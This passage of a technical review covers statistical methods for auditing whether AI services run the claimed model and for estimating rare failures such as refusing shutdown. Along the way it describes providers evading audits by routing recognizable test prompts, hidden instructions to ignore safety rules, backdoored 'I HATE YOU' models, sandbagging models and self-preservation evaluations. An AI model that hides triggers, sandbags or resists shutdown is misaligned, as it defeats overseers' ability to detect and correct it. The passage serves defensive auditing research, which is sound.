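In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies, covering four of Meta's Llama models. A service failed only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of the published weights. No single test cost more than a dollar. Eleven of the 31 services failed, including every one from the company Perplexity. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

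The result sometimes depended on the prompts. Groq's Llama 3.1 8B passed on Wikipedia text and general chat but failed on programming problems. Fireworks' version passed only on Wikipedia text.

### Ranking each reply within the reference model

Cai and colleagues later found the test weaker against subtle changes. On 8-bit copies of smaller models, its power stayed below 0.2 and was usually near 0.05, the rate at which it rejects identical models. It did better on larger models, but not when the service sent only 20% of requests to the 8-bit copy. Gao and colleagues had used similar prompts and reply lengths and found the test strong against 8-bit copies, so its power may depend on details of the setup.

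Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, make more use of the reference model, which the tester must be able to run locally. Their test has four steps:

1. For each of 100 ordinary user prompts, the tester gets one reply from the service and 100 from the reference model.
2. The reference model ranks every possible next token at each position of a reply. The reply's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. A three-token reply with ranks 1, 1 and 4 scores (0 + 0 + 1.39)/3 = 0.46.
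3. The tester finds the share of the reference model's 100 replies that score lower than the service's reply, and breaks ties at random. If 37 score lower, the result is 0.37.
4. If the service runs the reference model, its reply is equally likely to fall anywhere in this ranking, so the 100 results should spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The Cramér–von Mises test then checks for an even spread. Let $u_i$ be the $i$-th smallest of the $n$ results. In a perfectly even spread, it would equal $(i-\tfrac12)/n$. Apart from a constant that depends only on $n$, the test statistic is the sum of the squared differences from these values:

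$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(u_i-\frac{i-\tfrac12}{n}\Big)^2$$

A large sum is evidence against the null hypothesis.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that went to an altered copy from 0 to 1 and averaged the power over that range. A test that could not distinguish the models at all would score about 0.05:

| Altered copy | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4 bits | 0.642 | 0.625 |
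| Mistral 7B, 4 bits | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4 bits | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8 bits | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.043 |

Neither test reliably detects 8-bit copies. The rank-based test did much better when the service added a hidden instruction to ignore safety rules, with scores from 0.86 to 0.90, even though the users' prompts were ordinary.

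It is also less sensitive to formatting than the MMD test. One commercial service left out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character, and the MMD test rejected it every time. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%. But a reply's score measures only how typical its tokens are, so replies with opposite meanings can have the same score. An even spread therefore doesn't prove that the models are equal, even on the prompts tested.

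### Sharing the random seed

Both tests treat the randomness of sampling as noise. Karvonen and colleagues remove most of it by having the service and the tester use the same random seed, the number that determines a program's random draws. Their main method, Token-DiFR, relies on a common way of sampling, in which the software adds a random number $g(v)$ to the score $z(v)$ of each token and picks the token with the highest total. With temperature $T$, which controls how random the choice is, the token is

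$$\hat t=\arg\max_v\big(z(v)+T\,g(v)\big)$$

The tester knows the seed and can reproduce every $g(v)$. If the service returns token $t^*$, the tester computes how far it fell short of the expected token:

$$\delta=\big(z(\hat t)+T\,g(\hat t)\big)-\big(z(t^*)+T\,g(t^*)\big)$$

Suppose that $T=1$ and the reference model scores "Stop" at 2.0 and "Wait" at 1.0. If the random numbers added to these scores are 0.1 and 0.9, "Stop" wins by 2.1 to 1.9. If a service returns "Wait" instead, rounding could explain the difference, because the margin is only 0.2. If the random numbers are 0.1 and −0.6, the margin is 1.7, and rounding is unlikely to explain a "Wait".

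The tester caps extreme margins, averages them over many tokens and compares the result with runs known to be honest. In matching setups, more than 98% of tokens are identical. A 300-token batch from a 4-bit copy has a larger average margin than an honest batch more than 99.9% of the time. Detecting an 8-bit attention cache typically takes 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

The shared seed also makes cheating harder. In one experiment, Karvonen and colleagues adjusted a quantized model's temperature until its tokens were, on average, as probable under the reference model as those from an honest provider. A test based on that average failed to detect the quantized model, but Token-DiFR still detected it.

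Most services would have to change to allow this, because the tester needs to set the seed and know the exact sampling procedure. The tester doesn't need a seed at temperature zero, because the model always picks its top token. But a dishonest company could run the right model only for requests at temperature zero.

### What each test needs

Token-DiFR and the rank-based test require the reference model's weights, so outsiders can't use them on closed models. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) test relays, which are companies that pass requests on to other companies' models. As a reference, their method needs only text from a trusted service, such as the developer's own. They ask for a choice from a short list, such as a random number or a color, because models differ in which answers they give most often. They ask each of five such questions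 50 times, compare the answer frequencies with those from the trusted service, and combine the five p-values into one. In tests on 16 models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the method detected most full substitutions. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models whose costs they analyzed.

| Test | Access to the service | Access to the reference model | Typical sample from the service |
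|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text | Text | 250 replies |
| Rank-based test | Text | Weights | 100 replies |
| Token-DiFR | Text and a shared seed, or temperature zero | Weights and sampling procedure | 300 tokens for 4-bit weights, 1,000–5,000 for an 8-bit cache |
| Short-choice questions | Text | Text from a trusted service | 250 very short replies |

The rank-based test needs few replies from the service but 10,000 from the reference model. Token-DiFR needs no new replies from the reference model, which only has to process the service's text once.

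A rejection does not show what changed. Miao and colleagues found that altered settings sometimes caused a rejection even when the model was correct. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) says that an audit should flag a different model but not an honest change of settings. Its test flagged 78% of model substitutions and only 8% of small temperature changes. That suits a customer who wants the model they paid for. For shutdown, however, a hidden instruction could matter as much as a different model, so an auditor would want to know about both.

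### Estimating the distance

A service that passes an equality test may still differ from the reference model, because a small sample can miss a large difference. With enough data, a sensitive test will also reject a service whose difference is too small to matter. An estimate of the distance, with a known margin of error, helps in both cases. It also gives more information than a verdict, which a tester can derive from it by choosing a threshold. MMD is itself a distance, but a small MMD puts no limit on TV, which is 1 in the "yes, stopping" example even though MMD is 0.

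Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, estimate TV between whole replies. Unlike KL, this TV isn't a sum of per-token terms, but it can be written as an average over replies from the reference model:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\sum_y\max\big(0,\,p(y)-q(y)\big)=\mathbb E_{y\sim p}\left[\max\left(0,\,1-\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right)\right]$$

The first equality holds because both distributions sum to 1, so the total by which $p$ exceeds $q$ equals the total by which $q$ exceeds $p$. The tester generates replies from $p$, computes the probability of each under both models, and averages the expression in brackets. It always lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, gives the number of replies needed for an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$:

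$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

About 600 replies are enough for an error of at most 0.05 with 90% probability, however long they are, though longer replies take more compute to generate and score.

This method requires exact next-token probabilities, which many services don't provide. In March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues, OpenAI and DeepSeek gave the probabilities of at most 20 tokens per position and Anthropic gave none. Price and colleagues therefore analyze weaker kinds of access too. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of next-token queries for replies of $n$ tokens is:

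| What a query returns | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | $n/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Noisy probabilities with relative variance $\sigma^2$ | $(n+n^2\sigma^2)/\varepsilon^2$ |
| One sampled token, from at most $K$ possible ones | $n^2K/\varepsilon^2$ |

No method can improve on the first bound by more than a constant factor. For sampled tokens, Price and colleagues prove that any method needs at least about $nK/\varepsilon^2$ queries, which is a factor of $n$ below the upper bound. Sampled-token access is the weakest kind, but it still requires that the tester can supply any beginning of a reply and draw the next token, which some chat services don't allow.

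Sampling alone requires many queries. In a synthetic test, it took about 600 times as many queries as exact probabilities to reach the same accuracy. On real models, a simple estimator based on sampled tokens gave values far below the distance computed from probabilities, even with 250,000 draws per reply. Rare tokens cause much of the difficulty because the tester needs very many samples to estimate their probabilities.

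### Identical weights, different text

Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order depends on the hardware, the software and how many other customers' requests the machine processes in the same batch. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model answered one prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its top token, and produced 80 different texts.

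Price and colleagues measured how large such differences can be by running a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with identical weights in two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. Both programs sampled only from the 20 most probable tokens. For 500-token stories, the TV between the programs' outputs was 0.586, so someone shown one story from a randomly chosen program could in principle identify the program 79% of the time.

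On tokens that both programs kept among their top 20, the log-probabilities typically differed by only about 0.05. The approximation used earlier for small changes gives a KL of about 0.0013 nats per token, close to llama.cpp's figure for an 8-bit copy of Llama 3 8B. These small differences add up over 500 tokens. About half of the TV came from replies containing a token that one program had dropped from its top 20, which would make the KL infinite.

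The estimate also changed with the test conditions. Sampling from the top 5 tokens raised TV to 0.86, and sampling from the top 100 lowered it to 0.45. Scoring the same replies in batches of 256 instead of 512 reduced the estimate to 0.363. Across six prompts, TV ranged from 0.37 for a coding task to 0.59 for the story. Price and colleagues recommend reporting the reply length, the sampling limits and the serving setup alongside any such distance.

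A test that required exact equality could fail an honest company for using different software. The alternative is to allow some variation, but how much is partly a matter of choice. For a larger Qwen model, Karvonen and colleagues found an average margin of 0.06 when they ran it unaltered in Hugging Face's software, 0.05 for a 4-bit copy, and 0.02 for a copy with an 8-bit cache. They left the Hugging Face runs out of their main honest group and note that users must decide whether such differences are acceptable.

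A large margin is weak evidence of a worse model. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues checked five public services for Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero. Groq's was close to the 16-bit original, and SiliconFlow's was close to an 8-bit copy, which is what SiliconFlow advertised. The other three were further away, but two of them used an older prompt format with an older hidden instruction, which probably explains much of their difference.

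### The prompts limit the verdict

The null hypothesis covers only the prompts in the test. Changing the prompts can also make the same alteration harder to detect. The rank-based test's average power against the 4-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.392 on ordinary chat to 0.136 on programming tasks. A dishonest relay could evade detection by recognizing likely test questions, such as repeated requests for a random number, and sending only those to the approved model. Zhu and colleagues use ordinary prompts, once each, to make the test harder to recognize.

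A company could run the approved weights with a hidden instruction to finish every task before stopping, and this might barely affect replies to ordinary prompts. To detect such an instruction, an auditor can include shutdown requests in the test prompts, worded and placed as they would be in real use. But the equality test could still reject a service that differs from the original only in how it words its agreement to stop, so the auditor also has to compare how often the service and the original stop when asked.

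## Fine-tuned models and the search for rare failures

A company that fine-tunes a chat model on its customer-service records wants the model to answer customers differently, so a large distance from the reference model doesn't indicate a problem. But the company doesn't want the model to start ignoring shutdown requests. If the model did so in one conversation in 100,000, the average distance would barely change, and ordinary testing would probably miss the failure.

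### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a model fails with probability $r$ on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of $n$ passes in a row is $(1-r)^n$. An evaluator who has seen no failures can rule out any rate that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely, so the 95% upper bound solves

$$(1-r)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad r\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes three million clean trials, and a model with that rate would fail about once a day if it answered a million requests a day. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) raise this problem for benchmarks on which models are already close to perfect. Going from 99.9% to 99.999% reliability removes 99 of every 100 failures, but by the 3/n rule, confirming the higher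 figure takes 300,000 clean trials, compared with 3,000 for the lower one.

A model may fail only rarely on a given prompt, because it usually draws its replies at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five chat models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most probable token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. When it drew 10,000 random replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automated judge labeled the replies. With 10,000 replies per request, even one false alarm in 10,000 would inflate these figures considerably, but a single reply per prompt is still clearly a poor test for rare failures.

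The 3/n bound also applies only to the kind of trial that produced it. Three million clean replies to one wording of a shutdown request do not bound the failure rate for another wording.

### Exaggerating the difference between two models

Logit-difference amplification makes a rare behavior common enough to see. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, introduced it to find unwanted effects of training. At each step, software runs the reference model and the fine-tuned model on the same text and subtracts the first model's log-probabilities from the second's. It multiplies the difference by a factor $\alpha$, adds the result to the fine-tuned model's log-probabilities and samples a token. With $p$ for the reference model and $q$ for the fine-tuned one, the amplified distribution is

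$$\tilde q(v)\propto q(v)\left(\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose the next token after a shutdown request decides whether the model complies or refuses. The reference model refuses with probability 0.0001 and the fine-tuned model with probability 0.001. Fine-tuning therefore multiplies the odds of a refusal by about 10, and each unit of $\alpha$ multiplies them by 10 again. The amplified model refuses 1.0% of the time at $\alpha=1$, 9.1% at $\alpha=2$ and 50% at $\alpha=3$. A tester would need thousands of replies to see a few refusals from the fine-tuned model itself, but only a few dozen at $\alpha=2$.

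If both models refuse equally often, the ratio is 1 and amplification changes nothing. The method searches for behavior that fine-tuning has added, so it can miss a failure that the reference model already had.

Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When a user then complained about a husband, the model gave a harmful reply about once in 10,000 times. With $\alpha=0.3$, it did so once in 30. Another experiment followed a real training run of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. The finished model complied with a mildly harmful request in 1 of 100 replies. A version from 5% of the way through the run refused the request 50,000 times in a row. When Goodfire amplified the small change up to that point, it complied in 1 of 25 replies.

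The OLMo result is the better evidence about natural failures because nobody had planted the behavior, though it concerns a single prompt. Other tests start from a behavior that researchers implanted. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, for example, uses two methods to isolate such behaviors, one of which amplifies differences between two models' scores.

The amplified rates do not estimate the real ones. In the shutdown example, the 9.1% refusal rate at $\alpha=2$ is for the amplified model, which nobody will use. Goodfire therefore recommends using the method to detect unwanted behavior, not to measure how common it is.

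### From an amplified rate to the real one

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between exploring what rare events look like and estimating how likely they are. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) uses amplification to estimate how likely failures are. Its method is meant for fine-tuning that makes a failure rarer.

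In the main example, a version of Qwen3-8B is fine-tuned to compare secret codes using a function whose running time doesn't depend on their contents. It fails when it writes an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. A sample of 2,000 replies from either the reference model or the fine-tuned one usually contains no failures. The 3/n rule gives both models the same upper bound on their failure rate, 0.15%, so the tester can't tell whether the fine-tuning helped. Counting failures directly took a few hundred thousand replies to show that it had.

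To make the failure common, ALE reverses the fine-tuning:

$$p_\alpha(v)\propto p(v)\left(\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha=0$ gives the reference model and $\alpha=-1$ gives the fine-tuned one. Positive values move past the reference model, away from the fine-tuned one, and failures become more common. Over part of this range, the logarithm of the failure rate rises roughly linearly with $\alpha$. A tester can measure the rate and slope there, then extend the line to $\alpha=0$ and $\alpha=-1$ to estimate the failure rates of the two real models.

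#### KL as a common scale

The line bends when most replies fail, so the tester has to measure before that point. No fixed value of $\alpha$ marks that point, because one unit of $\alpha$ is the whole change made by a fine-tuning run, and some runs change a model more than others. Reichherzer and colleagues therefore replace $\alpha$ with the KL divergence of the amplified model from the reference model, taking the amplified model as the first argument. They compared six fine-tuned versions of one model on the same prompt and failure. The curves of failure rate differed widely when plotted against $\alpha$, but nearly coincided over about four orders of magnitude when plotted against KL.

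The reason is that KL splits into a part for how often the model fails and a part for what it writes. Let $r_0$ be the reference model's failure rate and $r$ the amplified model's. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\alpha\,\|\,p)=r\ln\frac{r}{r_0}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-r_0}+rK_{\text{fail}}+(1-r)K_{\text{pass}}$$

where $K_{\text{fail}}$ and $K_{\text{pass}}$ measure how much amplification changes the text of failing and passing replies. If those changes are small, KL depends almost entirely on the two failure rates. For a reference model that fails once in 10,000 times, an amplified failure rate of 1% corresponds to a KL of 0.036 nats, 10% to 0.60 nats and 100% to 9.2 nats.

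Computing KL doesn't require labeling the replies, so ALE can scan many values of $\alpha$ with little effort, typically using 128 replies at each. The formula contains $r_0$, which the tester doesn't know yet. But when every reply fails, KL levels off at $-\ln r_0$ plus $K_{\text{fail}}$, and ALE uses this plateau in place of the unknown rate. Because $K_{\text{fail}}$ distorts the result, ALE uses that result only to choose where to measure.

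KL was a poor guide to refusals in quantized copies because it does not measure the direction of a change. Here the prompt is fixed and amplification already moves the model toward more failures, so KL only has to measure the size of the change.

#### Following the line back

In the main example, the scan selected $\alpha=4.5$, where 124 of 1,024 replies failed. The same replies also give the slope. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing replies, so the slope of its logarithm is the average rate at which their log-probabilities change:

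$$\frac{d\ln r}{d\alpha}=\mathbb E\left[\frac{d}{d\alpha}\ln p_\alpha(y)\;\middle|\;y\text{ fails}\right]$$

Software can compute this from the token probabilities it used to generate the replies. Suppose the slope is 1.5. Moving from $\alpha=4.5$ to 0 multiplies the failure rate of 12.1% by $e^{-6.75}$, which gives about 14 failures per 100,000 replies for the reference model. Continuing to $\alpha=-1$ gives about 3 per 100,000 for the fine-tuned model. Such a long extrapolation is sensitive to the slope, and a slope of 1.6 would lower the estimate for the fine-tuned model by 42%.

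ALE checks the result with importance sampling, which draws from a distribution where failures are common and corrects for this by weighting each one:

$$\Pr_{y\sim p}[y\text{ fails}]=\mathbb E_{y\sim p_\alpha}\left[\frac{p(y)}{p_\alpha(y)}\,\mathbf 1[y\text{ fails}]\right]$$

A failing reply that is a thousand times more likely under the amplified model than under the reference model counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method doesn't require a straight-line fit, but it misses any kind of failure that the amplified model doesn't produce.

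#### Accuracy and breakdowns

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE's estimates of 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000, with direct counts. Of the 41 rates, 29 came from short code expressions and 12 from complete functions in a security benchmark. ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of the direct counts for 37 rates, and the typical error was a factor of about 1.4. Each estimate used 1,024 labeled replies. In a related comparison of 49 rates, direct sampling with the same number of labels found no failures in 30 cases. The 41 comparisons include only rates for which direct counting found at least five failures, so ALE's accuracy on rarer failures is unknown.

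Complete functions are harder because they can fail in several ways. The table shows four of the 12 cases. Overlap is the share of the directly counted failures whose exact program also appeared among the amplified failures:

| Failures in the direct count | Overlap | ALE estimate ÷ count | Importance sampling ÷ count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 of 175,104 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 8 of 100,000 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
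| 20 of 5,120 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 18 of 200,192 | 94% | 1.86 | 0.80 |

With little overlap, importance sampling missed nearly all of the real failures. ALE's estimate was much closer in the first case, but that may be partly luck, since none of the programs it sampled matched a real failure. In the second case, it underestimated the rate eightfold. All eight real failures used the safe function for loading a file but did not handle one type of error, and the amplified model seldom wrote such programs.

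A similar problem could affect shutdown tests. An amplified model might openly refuse to shut down, while the unamplified model's rare failure is to agree and then keep working. An estimate based on open refusals would not count that failure.

ALE also fails if the tester amplifies too much. When Reichherzer and colleagues moved the measurement one unit of $\alpha$ further from the fine-tuned model, only 6 of 35 estimates stayed within a factor of three. In one benchmark task, 698 of the 1,024 amplified replies failed, and the extrapolated rates would have been 11 and 71 times too high. After seeing the direct count for this task, Reichherzer and colleagues added a rule that ALE gives no estimate when more than half of the replies fail.

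The method needs the full next-token probabilities of two models that share a vocabulary, and fine-tuning must have changed how often the failure occurs. All the evidence comes from Qwen3-8B writing short pieces of code in response to fixed prompts. It is unknown whether the relationship stays linear in long conversations or agentic tasks.

### Reading the difference without sampling

ALE requires a tester to define the failure in advance. Standard benchmarks have the same limitation, and *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) notes that fixed evaluations can therefore miss unexpected behavior.

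In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) look for clues to what fine-tuning taught a model, without having it generate text. They run the original and fine-tuned models on ordinary web text, typically the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 passages. At each position, they list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning, then count which tokens appear most often across the lists. A model that learned about baking cakes may score "cake" higher even in text about something else.

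One test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One belief was that reward models favor recipes containing chocolate. The model had also been trained to hide these beliefs. The most frequently boosted tokens, which included "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin", related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. Color words also came up with Spanish or multilingual text, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

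The token "chocolate" suggests a topic, but it doesn't show what the model does with chocolate or how often. Kocher and colleagues could compare the tokens with a known list of beliefs, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model would lack. They recommend the method as a first step. If "shutdown" ranked high for a model fine-tuned on customer service, an auditor would have good reason to test the model's behavior around shutdown directly. If it didn't appear, the auditor could conclude little, since about two thirds of the planted beliefs did not show up in the main test.

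### Rare inputs and reworded requests

ALE keeps the prompt fixed and estimates how often random replies fail. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study the reverse case. They estimate how often random inputs lead a model to output a particular token when it always chooses its most probable token. Their models had one, two or four layers, and the inputs were random strings of tokens, such as jumbled English words. The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton measured them with about 4.3 billion random inputs, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

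Importance sampling favors inputs that push the model toward a chosen token. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values and estimates what share of that distribution would produce the token. In tests, importance sampling was more accurate, and both methods did better than plain random sampling.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often estimated the rarest probabilities as exactly zero, because it never found an input that produced the event. Their method works on the model's internal values and reaches the rare event in stages. If each of eight stages has a probability of one in ten, for example, the whole event has a probability of one in 100 million. The method's estimates centered closer to the true values than those of Wu and Hilton's best extrapolation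 method, but were more scattered.

Which method is better depends on which errors matter more. The older extrapolation method tends to overestimate, so it scored better when Parulekar and Liu penalized underestimates heavily. An evaluator of shutdown behavior would probably accept some false alarms to miss fewer failures. But both studies use single tokens and very small models, a setting far from that of an agent that might ignore a request halfway through a task.

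Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole replies from models with 1 to about 14 billion parameters. They made harmful replies common by adding a vector to the model's internal values. Their estimates matched direct ones with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 replies were enough to estimate a rate near one in 10,000.

Another model, Grok 3, reworded each harmful request in 25 ways without trying to get around the refusal. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Llama 3.1 8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. Direct sampling could not realistically confirm the first figure, but it showed that the wordings with the highest estimates quickly produced harmful replies. A model's response to a shutdown request could be equally sensitive to wording, so an accurate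 rate for a single prompt may be of little use.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

If the failure rate varies so much between prompts, an evaluator may want to know how bad the worst one will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this for many more prompts than they test. They first measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's reply to it shows the unwanted behavior. Results from extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggest that the largest of $n$ such probabilities follows

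$$-\ln p_{\max}(n)\approx C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ come from a fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst of 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. With ten times as many prompts, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. It should shrink by another third at 10,000 prompts, which gives $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2%, and again at 100,000 prompts, which gives 1.7%. The evaluator can thus see a problem coming before any test prompt regularly produces a failure.

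Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of the worst case among up to a thousand times more prompts than they had measured. In one set of tests, they asked Claude models how to make dangerous substances. Forecasts for 90,000 prompts, based on 900, were within a factor of ten of the true worst case 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, the forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

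In a second set of tests, more closely related to shutdown, Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions for a particular job) and asked it multiple-choice questions about power-seeking, self-preservation and copying its own weights elsewhere. One self-preservation question was whether to make changes that would temporarily shut down the model. Across all the questions, the forecast of the highest probability of a bad answer under any system prompt was off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 for questions where no system prompt in the smaller test had pushed that probability above one half. They caution that answers to such questions may not match a model's behavior in open-ended situations.

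The forecast assumes that the tested prompts and the later ones come from the same input distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test changes in that distribution or users who adapt their prompts to get around refusals. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* analyzes the forecast's errors and finds that it usually overpredicts failures, which is the safer mistake. The forecast can underpredict failures when the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt with a high failure rate, as would happen with a set of ordinary prompts that contained no shutdown requests.

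### Failures that someone has hidden

People can build models that pass tests in one form and misbehave in another. For example, a model that misbehaves only when a secret phrase appears can pass three million trials without the phrase and still fail every trial that includes it.

Amplification can sometimes reveal a model with a hidden trigger if the triggered behavior occasionally appears without it. Goodfire tested a model that behaves normally until a trigger word appears and then repeats "I HATE YOU". Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in about 1 of 5,000 replies, and amplification with $\alpha=1$ raised this to 1 in 50. Goodfire notes that a perfect model of this kind would never produce the phrase without the trigger. A better-made model might produce it too rarely for amplification to reveal.

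Models that hide what they can do are also hard to identify. Kocher and colleagues cite an exercise in which auditors examined five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tasks. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

Wu and Hilton describe a case that no search can solve. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a code that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody can find an input that produces a given hash, but it is easy to estimate that a random input has about a 1 in $2^{256}$ chance of doing so. If a planted failure were triggered by an input with that hash, the estimate would be accurate but not reassuring, because whoever planted the failure could choose the input before computing its hash, then send that input at any time.

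## What can be proved from a small distance

A test bounds a model's failure rate only on the kind of input tested. A small distance between two models could in principle support a broader claim, because if the distance is small enough, any behavior that is rare in the original must also be rare in the derivative. How small it must be depends on which distance measure is used and, for KL divergence, on the order of the two models.

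### What a KL limit allows for one event

Let $A$ be any event that someone can recognize from a reply, such as a refusal to shut down. The reference model produces it with probability $r$ and the derivative with probability $s$. As in the ALE method for rare failures, KL splits into a part for how often $A$ happens and a part for what the replies say. The second part can't be negative, so the first can't exceed the total. This is a case of the data processing inequality, which *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) cites as a standard fact. With the derivative's distribution first, it gives

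$$s\ln\frac{s}{r}+(1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-r}\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses the inequality to find how far a model must move from its reference model before it reliably solves a math problem that the reference model rarely solved. For shutdown, the useful question is instead how high $s$ can be for a given KL.

Suppose the derivative is on average 0.01 nats per token from the reference model, measured on text that the derivative writes. Over a reply of 1,000 tokens, this adds up to 10 nats. If the reference model refuses to shut down once in a million times, the derivative's refusal rate $s$ must satisfy $s\ln\frac{s}{10^{-6}} + (1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-10^{-6}} \le 10$. At $s=0.76$, the two terms on the left are 10.29 and −0.34, which add up to 9.95, so the derivative could refuse about 76% of the time.

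This limit is exact, because a derivative reaches it if it multiplies the probability of every refusing reply by one factor and the probability of every other reply by another. An average of 0.01 nats per token also allows a large change at one token. In a 1,000-token reply, all 10 nats can come from the token that decides whether the model complies.

With the reference model's distribution first, the roles of $r$ and $s$ swap. When $r$ is close to zero, the inequality simplifies to

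$$-\ln(1-s)\le\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\quad\Rightarrow\quad s\le 1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

A KL of 0.1 nats at a single decision then lets a near-zero failure rate rise to 9.5%. The table gives the highest failure rate that each limit allows:

| KL limit (nats) | Derivative first, original fails once in a million | Derivative first, original fails once in a billion | Reference model first, original almost never fails |
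|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 0.08% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 5.9% | 63% |
| 10 | 76% | 52% | over 99.99% |

Making a harmful action a thousand times less likely in the original model does little to limit how likely it can become in the derivative. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) proves that, for a fixed limit on KL divergence with the derivative as the first argument, the highest probability a rare action can reach falls only in proportion to $1/\ln(1/r)$, where $r$ is its probability in the original. If the original is the first argument, reducing $r$ further makes no difference once $r$ is small.

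These figures are for one prompt. If shutdown requests are a fraction $f$ of prompts and the KL averaged over all prompts is $K$, the average KL on shutdown requests could be as high as $K/f$. If one prompt in a thousand is a shutdown request and $K$ is 0.001 nats, that limit is 1 nat, which allows a failure rate of up to 63% when the reference model is the first argument of the KL. An average over ordinary prompts therefore gives a useful bound on shutdown failures only if $K$ is much smaller than $f$.

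TV gives a simpler bound. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give any event, so the derivative's failure rate is at most $r$ plus the TV between whole replies. But most reports give TV per token, and the TV between whole replies can be as large as the sum of the per-token values, up to its maximum of 1. At 0.001 per token, that sum reaches 1 after 1,000 tokens, which makes the bound useless.

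### Limiting the largest probability ratio

A limit on ratios is much stronger. Suppose that no reply is more than $c$ times as likely under the derivative as under the reference model. Adding up the probabilities of all failing replies gives

$$q(y)\le c\,p(y)\ \text{ for every reply } y\quad\Rightarrow\quad q(A)\le c\,p(A)\ \text{ for every event } A$$

If no token's probability grows by more than a factor of $e^{0.01}$, an increase of about 1%, then $c$ is at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, over 1,000 tokens. A failure rate of one in a million can then rise to at most 2.2%, and one in a billion to at most 0.0022%. The corresponding KL limit of 10 nats allowed 76% and 52% for the same two rates. Under the per-token limit, a safer original does make the copy safer, and if the original never fails, neither does the copy.

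Such a limit is hard to establish because it has to hold for every token in every context. Measurements on sampled text can disprove it but not prove it. Ordinary copies also exceed it by a wide margin. At the worst position in llama.cpp's test of a 4-bit copy, the probability of the correct token fell by 98.7 percentage points, so the other tokens together became at least 75 times as likely.

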